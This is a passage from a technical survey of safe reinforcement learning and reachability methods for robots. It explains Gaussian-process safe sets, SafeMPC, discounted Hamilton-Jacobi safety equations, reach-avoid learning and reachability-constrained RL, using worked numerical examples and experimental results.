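The variance formula doesn't contain the measured values y, so once the engineer has fixed the kernel's parameters, a surprising measurement moves the centre of the interval but doesn't widen it. Fisac and colleagues choose the parameters that make the recorded data most probable, and refit them with each new batch. With only a few measurements, this can produce a length scale that is too long and intervals that are too narrow.

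### From prediction errors to a safe set

Fisac and colleagues describe the robot's motion by ẋ = f(x, u, d(x)), where x is the state, u is the action and f is a known function. The unknown function d represents everything the model leaves out. During operation, the robot estimates how fast its state is changing and subtracts the model's prediction to get a noisy measurement of d at that state.

The Gaussian process turns these measurements into an interval for d at each state, which becomes the disturbance set there. If d has several components, the set is a box, and each side has to be a little wider for the whole box to contain d with the required probability. With two components, a 95% box needs intervals of about 97.5% each. The computer then solves the continuous-time backward recursion on a grid with a different disturbance set at each point. States the robot has explored tend to get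 narrow sets, so the certified region can grow with experience.

As in the least restrictive filter, a backup policy takes over from the learning algorithm at the edge of the safe set. Recomputing the set takes seconds or minutes, during which the robot may find that the old disturbance set was wrong. After each measurement, the robot therefore updates the Gaussian process and calculates the probability that d at its current state still lies within the interval used for the certificate. If this probability falls below a threshold, the backup policy takes over even if the safety value V still classes the state as safe.

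For example, suppose the certificate used a 95% interval of −1.96 to 1.96 at some state. If new data move the mean to 0.5 and halve the standard deviation to 0.5, the local confidence rises to 99.8%. If they move the mean to 1.5 instead, with the same reduction in standard deviation, it falls to 82%, which would trigger the backup policy if the threshold were 90%. Choosing a higher initial probability makes the safe set smaller. Lowering the threshold lets the robot go further into a region where its model is failing.

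### Three flights with a quadrotor

The researchers tested the framework on real quadrotors. A policy-gradient algorithm learned vertical flight between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m above it. The safety model had two dimensions, altitude and vertical speed. A separate onboard controller kept the vehicle level.

In one flight, the learning algorithm started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so it first let the quadrotor fall. The backup policy commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. It kept intervening for the next few seconds, which slowed learning because the algorithm couldn't observe the effects of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the algorithm could make the vehicle climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following a target that alternated between 0.1 m and 1.5 m. The quadrotor never crashed. This flight tested only the safety filter, with a fixed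 disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s².

Another flight started from the same range but let the quadrotor learn its disturbance set. After 10 seconds of data, the computer took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set, which was too permissive. As the quadrotor descended, it measured disturbances close to the edge of the predicted interval, and the online check repeatedly switched control to the backup policy. A set computed from 20 seconds of data was larger than the original set but smaller than the one that was too permissive. With that set in place, the check did not intervene again.

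For the remaining test, the researchers fixed the disturbance range at ±2 m/s² and switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. The fan's effect was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground several times without the online check, but when the check was on, the backup policy kept it out of the disturbed region. These demonstrations covered only a handful of flights, so they don't give a failure rate, but the fan comparison is direct evidence that the check can catch an error the original disturbance set did not cover.

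### What 95% at each state is worth

Each of the framework's 95% intervals contains the true disturbance with probability 0.95, provided the Gaussian process describes the disturbance well. A flight passes through many states, and if the errors at 100 of them were independent, the probability that all 100 intervals contain the true disturbance would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

The errors are correlated because a smooth disturbance takes similar values at nearby states. If all 100 states lie within a small fraction of a length scale, their intervals tend to hold or fail together, and the joint probability can be close to 95%. The pointwise figure alone doesn't determine where a particular flight falls between this case and independent errors. An engineer who wants a 95% joint probability for 100 chosen states, whatever the correlation, can use a 99.95% interval at each. That widens the intervals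 from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard deviations and shrinks the safe set, and it still doesn't cover the states in between.

Fisac and colleagues answer this objection by noting that a disturbance outside its interval isn't always harmful. An unexpected upward push near the floor, for example, makes the quadrotor safer. More importantly, the intervals don't have to be right everywhere. The robot can leave the set of states where V ≤ −α, for some α ≥ 0, only by crossing its boundary, where V = −α. If the true disturbance lies within its interval at every point of that boundary, the backup policy can keep the robot inside the set, however wrong the model is elsewhere. For the braking car, the boundary for α = 5 contains the states from which, according to the certificate, the car can stop with exactly 5 m to spare.

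From this result they derive a global confidence, the probability that the intervals are correct everywhere on at least one such boundary between the robot's current safety value and zero. If the backup policy takes over when this confidence falls to, say, 95%, the robot stays safe forever with a probability of at least 95%. This claim covers the whole trajectory, so in principle it meets the objection.

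The global confidence is hard to compute because every boundary contains infinitely many states. Fisac and colleagues suggest checking a sample of points, but the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 at a time. The probability also depends on the kernel and its fitted parameters, which can be misleading when there is little data, as the faulty safe set in the second flight shows. A single surprising measurement could also lower the confidence well below the threshold before the backup policy reacts. All the flights with an online check used the local version, which they describe as a heuristic, so the hardware results don't test the global guarantee.

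### Bounds that hold at every state together

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use confidence bounds that are meant to hold at all states together. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f and the estimate μ_n after n measurements satisfy

‖f(x, u) − μ_n(x, u)‖ ≤ β_n · σ_n(x, u)

for every state x, every action u and every n. There is then one event that either happens or doesn't. If it happens, every certificate computed from the bounds is correct, and the number of states the robot visits makes no difference.

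For a Gaussian process, the multiplier that achieves this is

β_n = B + 4s·√(C_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper limit on the complexity of the model error, s is the noise level, and C_n is the information capacity, the most that n measurements could reveal about the error. With B = 1, s = 0.1 and C_n = 20, β_n is about 2.96 at 95% confidence and 3.20 at 99.99%. Raising B from 1 to 2 adds 1 to β_n. The formula is therefore much more sensitive to B, which the engineer has to assume, than to the confidence level.

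Berkenkamp and colleagues certify a region with a Lyapunov function instead of a safety value. A Lyapunov function v is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. Consider the region where v(x) ≤ c. If a policy makes v fall at every step from every state in this region except the target, a system that starts in the region never leaves it and eventually converges to the target. Control theorists call this a region of attraction. If the region also lies within the constraints, all its states are persistently safe.

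Because the dynamics are uncertain, the method compares the current value of v with the highest value it could plausibly have after one step. Suppose v is 1.0 now and the model predicts 0.8. With an uncertainty of 0.15, the worst case is 0.95, which is still a fall. With an uncertainty of 0.25, the worst case is 1.05, so the state fails the check. The computer can check only a grid of states, so v must fall by more than a margin that covers the states in between. This margin is the grid spacing multiplied by a limit on how fast the change in v can vary from one state to the next.

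The algorithm starts from a policy that is already safe in a small region. It considers only states and actions that are guaranteed to keep the system in that region, and takes measurements where the model is most uncertain among them. It then improves the policy and recalculates the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version never leaves the true region of attraction. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, it explores at least as much as a baseline that starts with the same safe set and can learn the dynamics inside that set to a chosen accuracy.

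A region of attraction is usually smaller than the largest feasible set because it contains only states from which one particular policy reaches the target. For example, it excludes states from which a car could circle a track safely forever but never settle at the target.

The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, which a motor of limited strength has to keep upright. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay within the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The researchers found the theoretical value of the multiplier β too conservative and set it to 2 instead. They acknowledge that the condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly over all states. The experiment therefore relied on the same kind of pointwise confidence as the quadrotor flights.

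### Planning a way back to a known safe set

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, a method that uses a small terminal set and a backup policy that can keep the robot in it forever, instead of computing a large safe region. At every step, a planner looks for a short sequence of actions that satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set.

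The plan has to work for every plausible version of the dynamics, so the planner predicts an ellipsoid of possible states for each future step. It moves the current ellipsoid using a linear approximation of the model, then enlarges it to cover three errors. The first is the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre. The second comes from the linear approximation and grows with the square of the ellipsoid's radius. The third arises because the model error may differ from its value at the centre, by an amount that grows with the radius. The ellipsoids would quickly become too large if the robot followed a fixed list of actions, so the plan includes corrections that steer the robot back towards the centre. The planner accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one fits inside the terminal set.

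A five-step plan can keep the robot safe forever because every valid plan ends in the terminal set, where the backup policy can take over. After the robot carries out the first action, the remaining four still lead there. The robot switches to a new valid plan if the planner finds one, and otherwise continues with the old one. Either way, it has a safe continuation at the next step, and the same reasoning applies at every step after that.

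The probability of failure doesn't build up over time either, because every plan relies on the same event, that the confidence bounds contain the true dynamics everywhere, and the method assumes deterministic dynamics with noise only in the measurements. An extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), contrasts this with planners that limit the probability of collision separately at each time step, which lets the risk accumulate.

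For the braking car, the terminal set could contain every state in which the car has stopped short of the wall. If the planner plans four half-second steps ahead, the car can lose at most 16 m/s before the plan ends, so it can never go faster than that, even with a kilometre of clear road. A longer horizon would permit higher speeds, but the ellipsoids would have more time to grow.

Koller and colleagues found the same trade-off on a simulated pendulum with horizons of one to five steps. With one step, the algorithm could explore only slightly beyond the terminal set. Four steps gave the most information about the dynamics. With five, the accumulated uncertainty made the planner too cautious, especially early on. When the algorithm also planned a separate trajectory for its task, which shared only the first action with the safe plan, exploration improved for every horizon except one step.

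This experiment also fixed β at 2, and the researchers built the terminal set from the pendulum's true region of attraction, which an engineer working with unknown dynamics wouldn't have. They say such a set is hard to find for general systems. The 2019 version slightly relaxes the requirement by letting the backup policy leave the terminal set as long as it never violates the constraints.

### How smooth the unknown dynamics must be

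All these methods estimate the model error at states the robot hasn't visited. A finite set of measurements isn't enough for this if the error can jump by any amount between nearby states, as it would at the edge of a patch of ice. The methods therefore assume that the error is smooth, in one of two senses.

A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some constant L, its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose the car decelerates at exactly 7 m/s² when braking at 10 m/s. If its deceleration can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, then its deceleration at 20 m/s must be between 6 and 8 m/s². If it can change by up to 0.3 m/s², the range is 4 to 10 m/s².

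Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance is a Lipschitz function of the state and that the Gaussian process has a Lipschitz prior mean and kernel. These conditions make the equations of motion well defined and ensure that a disturbance strictly inside its interval will stay inside for at least a short time. The framework also assumes that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, which was not true of the fan. It further assumes that the disturbance's effect doesn't depend on the robot's action, though the researchers say this simplification isn't essential.

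Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the known model, the model error and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, and use the Lipschitz constants to calculate the margin between grid points. Their formula for β_n also requires the model error to be a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on different points. The sum's norm, a measure of its complexity, must be at most B. This is a stronger condition than Lipschitz continuity, since any such function is Lipschitz if the kernel is differentiable.

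SafeMPC makes the same assumption about the model error. The 2018 version also requires the known model to be twice continuously differentiable, so that the planner can bound the error of its linear approximation. The 2019 version requires only that the known model and the model error be Lipschitz continuous and that the confidence bounds hold jointly at a finite number of points in each step.

The engineer has to supply B and the Lipschitz constants. If B is too small, the multiplier β_n no longer guarantees the stated confidence. Distribution-free error bounds, which researchers later applied to learned dynamics, don't require B.

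### Updating the safety value without a grid

The Gaussian process framework still has to solve the reachability problem on a grid whenever the disturbance set changes, which is practical only for systems with few dimensions. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai replace the grid with simulated trajectories. Before deployment, they use reinforcement learning to train a backup policy whose inputs are the state and an uncertain physical parameter, such as the mass of a load.

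During operation, the robot uses Bayesian linear regression to estimate the parameter from its own motion, and keeps a range of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. At each step, it simulates the backup policy for many values in that range and records the worst constraint value. If that value leaves too little margin, the backup policy takes over. As the range narrows, the robot can move more freely.

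Shih and colleagues prove that this procedure never overstates the best achievable safety over the simulated horizon, provided the range is a finite list of values that includes the true one. They compare the backup policy with the best possible policy for the true parameter, which must be at least as safe. The guarantee no longer holds for a continuous range, where the procedure can test only a sample of values. The simulation can also miss a violation that is already unavoidable but happens after the finite horizon ends.

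The method assumes that the equations of motion are correct except for the values of a few parameters, instead of assuming a smoothness limit on an unknown function. The robot can therefore learn quickly from little data, but the model has no term for effects that the equations leave out.

Shih and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials per setting to compare the method with a safe set computed from a fixed, inaccurate parameter. The two approaches performed similarly from random starting states, which rarely led to danger. The table gives the percentage of trials without a collision from more difficult starting states, using the wider of two ranges for the true parameter.

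| System | Dimensions | Fixed parameter | Updated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85 | 99.5 |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5 | 39.5 |
| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 64.5 | 87 |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85 | 95 |

Each update took between 0.10 and 0.25 seconds on these systems. The damping coefficient in the damped arm's model was wrong and was never corrected, so the gain there suggests that the method tolerates some errors it doesn't estimate. In a separate test, adding the safety check to a planner for a two-link arm reduced collisions from 21 to 4 in 100 runs.

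The three-link arm without damping still collided in most trials, even though every trial began from a state the researchers considered safe. They explain that damping makes it easier to learn a good backup policy. A more accurate estimate of the load can't prevent a collision if the backup policy hasn't learned to avoid it.

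## Computing the safety value by reinforcement learning, from 2018

Shih and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy, then judged each state by simulating that policy. Reinforcement learning can also estimate the safety value itself. A neural network replaces the grid, so memory use no longer grows a hundredfold with each dimension, and the algorithm learns from observed transitions instead of a formula for the dynamics. Researchers had to change the backward recursion to make this work, and each change they have tried since 2018 has its own drawback.

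### Why the original recursion is hard to learn

Many of these methods build on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After each transition from s to s′, the algorithm computes a target from the observed reward and its current estimate at s′, then moves Q(s, a) slightly towards that target. The estimate at s′ may be wrong, especially early in training. Ordinary Q-learning recovers from such errors because the recursion behind it is a contraction.

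A recursion T turns one value function into another. It is a contraction if there is a number κ below 1 such that, for any two value functions V₁ and V₂,

max over s of |T V₁(s) − T V₂(s)| ≤ κ · max over s of |V₁(s) − V₂(s)|.

Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by κ or less. Only one function is unchanged by a sweep, and repeated sweeps converge to it from any starting guess. For discounted rewards, κ is the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, it takes 69 sweeps to halve an error.

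The undiscounted safety recursion, V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}, is not a contraction. If a policy leaves a car parked 10 m from a wall, the next state is the same as the current one, so the recursion becomes V = max{−10, V}, which every number from −10 upwards satisfies. If a network's estimate is +3, further training on this transition will never correct it. A grid-based method can avoid this problem by starting from h, which is never above the true value. A neural network's estimates can't be relied on to stay at or below the true value, because adjusting the weights for one state also shifts the estimates for others, sometimes upwards.

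Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem even on a grid in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018). They computed the states from which a point mass with limited acceleration can stay within a permitted range of positions and speeds. The undiscounted recursion did not converge when they started it from zero everywhere. Their discounted version, also started from zero, came within 0.0003 of the solution it had reached from the usual starting guess.

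### The discounted safety equation

The equation that much later work uses comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}.

The guess for V(s′) appears only in the second term, which is multiplied by γ, and taking a maximum or minimum never widens the largest gap between two guesses, so the recursion is a contraction with κ = γ. For the parked car, the only solution is now −10. If the estimate starts at +3 and γ is 0.99, the error of 13 shrinks by 1% per sweep, and the estimate falls below zero after 27 sweeps.

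The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends, the state's value is its present constraint value. If it continues, the value is the worse of the present constraint value and the next state's value. At γ = 0.99 an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so a violation several hundred steps away has little effect on the state's value.

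The Q-learning version uses the target (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}. After training, the backup policy takes the action with the lowest Q, and the safety filter rejects any action with Q above zero. Neither needs a dynamics model, whereas the grid-based filter needed one to predict the next state.

Fisac and colleagues compared their Q-learning results with analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and backup policies for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. Systems of that size are too large to solve on a grid, so the evidence that the learned sets are accurate comes from smaller systems. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists the 2019 method as deterministic, with no disturbance, whereas the 2018 method handled an adversarial disturbance in three dimensions. Researchers later reintroduced the adversary by training it alongside the agent.

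Errors in a model can still affect a method that needs no dynamics model. The algorithm learns that a violation is unavoidable from a given state by using trajectories that end in a violation, and these are harmless only in a simulator. If the simulated car brakes harder than the real one can on a wet road, even a perfectly learned certificate will certify some unsafe gaps as safe, just as the computed one did.

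### How discounting certifies doomed states

Suppose that, whatever the agent does, h is −1 for n steps and then +0.1 for good. The true safety value at the start is +0.1. In the discounted equation, V is +0.1 at the violation, and each step back from it multiplies V + 1 by γ. At the start, therefore,

V = 1.1·γ^n − 1.

At γ = 0.99, this value is +0.005 for n = 9 and −0.005 for n = 10. The violation is certain in both cases, but the certificate classifies the state with n = 10 as persistently safe. A higher γ gives an earlier warning but slows learning.

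| γ | Earliest correct warning, in steps before the violation | Sweeps needed to halve an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 953 | 6,932 |

These figures depend on the size of the violation. If h rose to +1 instead of +0.1, the certificate with γ = 0.99 would be right up to 68 steps ahead. The warning time in seconds also depends on the length of a step. Nine steps last 0.9 seconds at ten decisions a second but only 0.18 seconds at fifty, so an engineer who speeds up the control loop has to raise γ to keep the same warning time.

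Discounting does little harm when the violation follows quickly. At speed 3, the toy car from the hand-worked example needs a gap of 6 to avoid passing the wall. With a gap of 5, it passes the wall within three steps. Its true safety value is +1, and its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is +0.90.

The direction of the error is always the same. The equation can be rewritten as

V(s) = h(s) + γ·max{0, min over a of V(s′) − h(s)},

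which shows that lowering γ can only lower V. The discounted value is therefore never above the true one. Every persistently safe state passes the test, but so do some doomed ones.

Discounting can also make the backup policy choose an unsafe route when a safe one is available. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between two routes. On the first, h stays at −0.01 forever, and the value is −0.01. On the second, h is −1 for 200 steps and +0.1 from then on, which gives a value of −0.85. A policy that minimises the discounted value takes the second route and violates the constraint.

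The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, because the solution approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1. The estimates converge quickly at first, while γ is low, and each solution then serves as the starting guess for the next. This works well in exact arithmetic, because the solution for any γ below 1 lies at or below the true value, and even the undiscounted recursion converges correctly from such a starting guess.

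A neural network's approximation errors can break that condition, and training may stop well short of γ = 1. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained this method as a baseline for humanoid robots, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99. In the example above, γ = 0.99 gives at most nine steps of warning.

### Keeping the sign but losing the margin

Another way to discount is to multiply only the future value:

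V(s) = max{h(s), γ·min over a of V(s′)}.

For a fixed policy, the solution is the largest value of γ^t·h(s_t) along the trajectory. Multiplying by γ^t can't change the sign of h, so every doomed state has a positive value. In the example, V is 0.1·γ^n, which is positive for every n.

The problem is that every persistently safe state gets the value zero. If h is bounded and the agent never violates the constraint, γ^t·h(s_t) approaches zero from below as t grows, so its worst value over an infinite future is zero. A car parked 1 m from the wall gets the same value as one parked 100 m away, and the backup policy has no basis for choosing between safe actions. The sign is also hard to learn. At γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.1 that is 230 steps away gives a value below 0.01, which could easily be lost in a network's approximation error.

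In the 2018 formulation, Akametalu and colleagues avoided this by shifting the constraint function before discounting it. They limited it to the range from −L to L. In the convention where negative values are safe, their method adds L so that no value is negative, applies the discount and then subtracts L again:

Z(s) = −L + the worst value over t of γ^t·(h(s_t) + L).

Discounting now pulls distant constraint values towards −L, the safest possible value, instead of towards zero. This preserves a margin for safe states. For instance, if h stays at −0.5, Z is −0.5 for any γ. But the sign can again be wrong. With L = 1, the example gives 1.1·γ^n − 1, as in the 2019 equation. With L = 2 and γ = 0.99, the sign is wrong even when the violation is only five steps away.

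Akametalu and colleagues derived a stricter threshold that corrects the error. If the worst moment on any trajectory is known to come within m steps, no doomed state can have a Z below −L·(1 − γ^m), so any state with a lower Z is safe. With L = 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 10, the threshold is −0.096, and the certificate correctly rejects the doomed state whose value is −0.005. With m = 500, the threshold is −0.993, and the certificate also rejects nearly every safe state. The threshold is therefore useful only if γ is very close to 1 or dangers develop quickly.

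Because the recursion is a contraction, the researchers could also solve a problem on a coarse grid and use the answer as the starting guess for a finer one. For the point mass, this cut the total computing time on the finest grid from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. For a three-dimensional game of pursuit and evasion, it saved less than two seconds out of 352.

In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) returned to the form that keeps the sign. They argue that earlier recursions either were contractions or gave the correct reachable set, but not both. A related paper, *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criticises the 2019 equation for adding the discount ad hoc.

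El-Hajj and colleagues work in continuous time and mainly consider an agent that must reach a target. Their function g is negative inside the target, and the value is the smallest e^(−λt)·g(s_t) that the agent can attain, where λ is a positive discount rate. The same arguments apply when the agent must avoid a set. In the convention used for h, this case gives the continuous-time counterpart of V = max{h, γ·min V(s′)}. El-Hajj and colleagues start from the control barrier-value function of Choi and colleagues. The multiplier grows with time in the version described earlier but shrinks here, which makes the recursion a contraction.

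They prove that the recursion has a unique solution, that this solution also satisfies the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and that a discrete-time version converges to it. In numerical experiments, the boundaries of the computed sets matched those from Hamilton-Jacobi solvers.

This helps anyone who needs only the set, because the discount no longer moves its boundary. Over an infinite horizon, the value still loses the margin, since it is exactly zero at every state from which the agent can't reach the target. Over a finite horizon, the values of those states are nonzero but small. For example, at γ = 0.99 a constant margin of 1 shrinks to 0.0066 over 500 steps.

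### Reaching a target without a violation

A robot that stays still forever may be persistently safe, but it never delivers anything. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted equation to reach-avoid problems, in which the agent has to reach a target without violating the constraint on the way. They describe the target by a function l that is at or below zero inside it. The undiscounted equation is

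V(s) = max{h(s), min{l(s), min over a of V(s′)}},

and the agent can succeed from s exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. The inner minimum records the closest approach to the target, and the outer maximum cancels a success that comes after a violation. This recursion isn't a contraction either, so Hsu and colleagues discount it:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·max{l(s), h(s)} + γ·max{h(s), min{l(s), min over a of V(s′)}}.

If the episode ends now, the agent has succeeded only if it is already in the target. Discounting therefore raises V, so the error is on the cautious side for every γ. As a counterpart to the earlier example, suppose h is always −1, while l is 1 for n steps and −0.1 from then on. The discounted value is 1 − 1.1·γ^n, which at γ = 0.99 is −0.005 for n = 9 and +0.005 for n = 10. The agent reaches the target in both cases, but the certified set excludes the starting state for n = 10. Hsu and colleagues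 prove that the certified set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, and that Q-learning with this equation converges under conditions like those for ordinary Q-learning.

A reach-avoid certificate establishes persistent safety only if the agent can stay safe after reaching the target. If the target for the braking car is the set of states in which it has stopped short of the wall, every certified state is persistently safe. But if the target is any gap of 5 m or less, a car moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 m is also certified. It brakes fully for 17 m and reaches the target without a violation, but it is still moving at about 11 m/s and then hits the wall.

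For systems small enough to solve exactly, the researchers checked the learned sets against analytic and numerical solutions. One of these systems was a particle that moves steadily upwards and steers sideways between obstacles. For two larger systems, they used repeated random simulation. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, the largest system had six dimensions, which is about the practical limit for grids.

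The exact solution errs on the side of caution, but a neural network can still err either way. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned policy as untrusted and place it under a supervisory controller that uses model predictions. This restores a guarantee of no violations, but the guarantee again depends on the model.

### Multi-step targets for humanoid robots

All these equations compute the target for a state from the estimate for the next state. Chen and colleagues point out that information about a violation therefore travels back only one step per update, and that errors in the estimates spread along with it. A learner could instead wait until each trajectory ends and use the worst constraint value it observed, but those targets vary a great deal, and a robot in continuous operation may never complete a trajectory.

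λ-reachability is a compromise between the two. Its target is

y = max{h(s_t), h(s_{t+1}), …, h(s_{t+n−1}), b}.

The target covers a random number of steps n. After each step, it adds another with probability λ, so the average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. The last entry b is the current estimate V(s_{t+n}) with probability δ^n, and otherwise a number too low to affect the maximum. Chen and colleagues prove that the recursion is a contraction for any δ below 1, and that its solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as λ approaches 1. In the 2019 equation, raising γ improves accuracy but weakens the contraction, whereas here δ can stay fixed while λ rises.

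For λ below 1, the method can still certify doomed states, because leaving out the estimate sometimes leaves out a violation. In the earlier example, where h is −1 and then +0.1, the solution for λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.95 first has the wrong sign 24 steps before the violation, compared with 10 steps for the 2019 equation at γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.99, the number rises from 24 to 50 steps.

The experiments used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. Its tasks were to keep its balance on flat ground, cross slopes and stairs, and avoid moving obstacles. The researchers trained a policy for each task and then learned that policy's safety value, so the certificate describes the policy's feasible set, not the largest possible one. To collect unsafe examples, they pushed the robot towards danger at the start of each episode. One measure was how far ahead of an actual violation the value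 turned positive, as a share of the longest possible warning.

Chen and colleagues report that their method located the boundary of the safe set and estimated margins more accurately than the one-step baseline, both in simulation and on the real robot. Part of this gain may come from the baseline's final discount of 0.99, which limits how early it can warn. For the reference labels, the researchers also assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe afterwards, and they acknowledge that this could bias the labels.

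### Combining reward and safety in one value

A certificate tells an agent which actions to avoid but not how to perform a task, and from 2022 researchers developed several ways to seek reward inside a learned safe set. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put both aims into a single value. Without a disturbance, and with h negative for safe states, their equation is

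Q(s,a) = (1 − γ)·min{r, −h(s)} + γ·min{r + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′), −Q_safe(s,a)}.

Here r is the reward, never negative, and Q_safe is the discounted safety value from the 2019 equation, computed for the agent's current policy. The safety margin, −Q_safe, caps the reward that the agent can expect. Where the margin is negative, no amount of reward can make up for it. Where the margin is larger than the expected reward, the cap has no effect and the agent can concentrate on its task.

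The reward and the margin therefore need comparable scales. A reward of 1 per step adds up to about 100 at γ = 0.99, while a margin of 5 m would cap the value at about 5. Rao and colleagues rescale the safety margin to match the task's returns.

The two values depend on each other. The policy picks the action with the highest Q, Q_safe measures the safety of that policy, and Q_safe caps Q. Each recursion is a contraction if the other value (or the policy) stays fixed, but the researchers could not show this for the combined system. A tiny change in Q can switch the preferred action and make Q_safe jump.

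They solve this by updating Q_safe in much larger steps than Q, so the safety estimate can catch up with the policy before the policy changes much. They prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, learning converges to a set of solutions that maximise reward subject to safety.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the resulting policy stays safe at all times, but this holds only in the limit as γ approaches 1, because Q_safe inherits the discounting error of the 2019 equation. The safety recursion also averages over random next states, so an action can pass despite a chance of reaching a doomed state. For example, if an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state with safety value +1 and a 90% chance of leading to one with value −1, the average is −0.8 and the action can pass.

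The researchers report stable training and near-zero violations at test time in experiments on simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. Those experiments used neural networks, which the convergence proof does not cover.

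## Seeking reward inside the safe set, from 2022

The certificates of 2018 to 2021 mostly came with a policy that optimized only for safety. For the braking car, such a policy brakes at once, even with a kilometre of clear road ahead, because stopping sooner always leaves a bigger gap. An engineer can pair it with a reward-seeking policy and switch between the two, as the least restrictive filter does. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL), Yu and colleagues instead train a single policy to seek reward and stay safe. They argue that an agent needs its safest action only at the edge of the feasible set, so a policy that takes it everywhere gives up reward unnecessarily.

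### One policy, two kinds of starting state

RCRL gives the policy a different objective depending on whether it can stay safe indefinitely from its starting state. Let R^π(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s under policy π, and V^π(s) the worst future violation. For starting states in the largest feasible set, the policy should maximise the average of R^π(s) while keeping V^π(s) ≤ 0 in every one of them. For all other starting states, it should minimise the average of V^π(s).

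A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s should therefore do its task as well as it can without crashing. At the same speed, a car 22 m away will crash whatever it does, so the policy should ignore reward and only reduce the overshoot.

The safety value here is defined for the current policy, so the recursion needs no minimum over actions: V^π(s) = max{h(s), V^π(s′)}, where s′ is the state that the policy's action leads to. The algorithm learns the discounted form of this equation, so it can still classify some states as safe when a violation is bound to follow.

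### A price for danger in every state

Algorithms often handle a constraint by penalising violations, with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. They train the policy to maximise its reward minus the multiplier times the constraint value. They raise the multiplier while the policy violates the constraint and lower it while the policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

A limit on expected cost is a single constraint, so it needs only one Lagrange multiplier. RCRL needs a constraint for each starting state, because an average over them can meet the limit even if a few lead to a crash. Yu and colleagues therefore make the multiplier a function of the state, λ(s), and represent it with a neural network, an idea they take from *Feasible Actor-Critic*. The multiplier can then be high at dangerous starting states and zero at the others.

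The largest feasible set still appears in the problem, and nobody knows it in advance. Yu and colleagues replace the problem with a surrogate that averages over all starting states:

minimise over π, maximise over λ: E[−R^π(s) + λ(s)·V^π(s)].

During training, the multipliers λ(s) separate feasible states from infeasible ones. In a feasible state, the policy can bring V^π(s) to zero or below, and λ(s) settles at a finite value. In an infeasible state, V^π(s) stays positive, so λ(s) keeps growing until reward hardly matters there, as the original problem requires.

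Training would diverge if the multiplier grew without limit, so the algorithm caps it. Yu and colleagues prove that the surrogate problem's solution approaches the original problem's solution as the cap goes to infinity, if each problem has a unique solution. With a finite cap, the policy can still violate the constraint when doing so earns enough reward. If a violation of 0.1 earns 5 extra units of reward from some feasible start, the policy avoids the violation only when λ(s) exceeds 50, so a cap of 10 would not prevent it.

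### Three learning speeds

The convergence proof requires the estimates of reward and safety to learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. This gives the estimates time to become accurate for each new policy, and the policy time to adapt to each new set of penalties. A faster multiplier would keep raising the penalty for dangers that the policy was already learning to avoid.

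The proof requires the policy's learning rate to become negligible compared with that of the estimates, and the multiplier's to become negligible compared with the policy's. In the quadrotor experiment, the rate for the estimates fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ and the policy's fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The ratio of the policy's rate to the estimates' rate therefore rose from one fifth to one, whereas the proof requires it to fall toward zero. Some separation in speed remained because the algorithm updated the policy only every fourth step and the multiplier every twelfth. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, which a quadrotor doesn't have.

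### The claim to the largest feasible set

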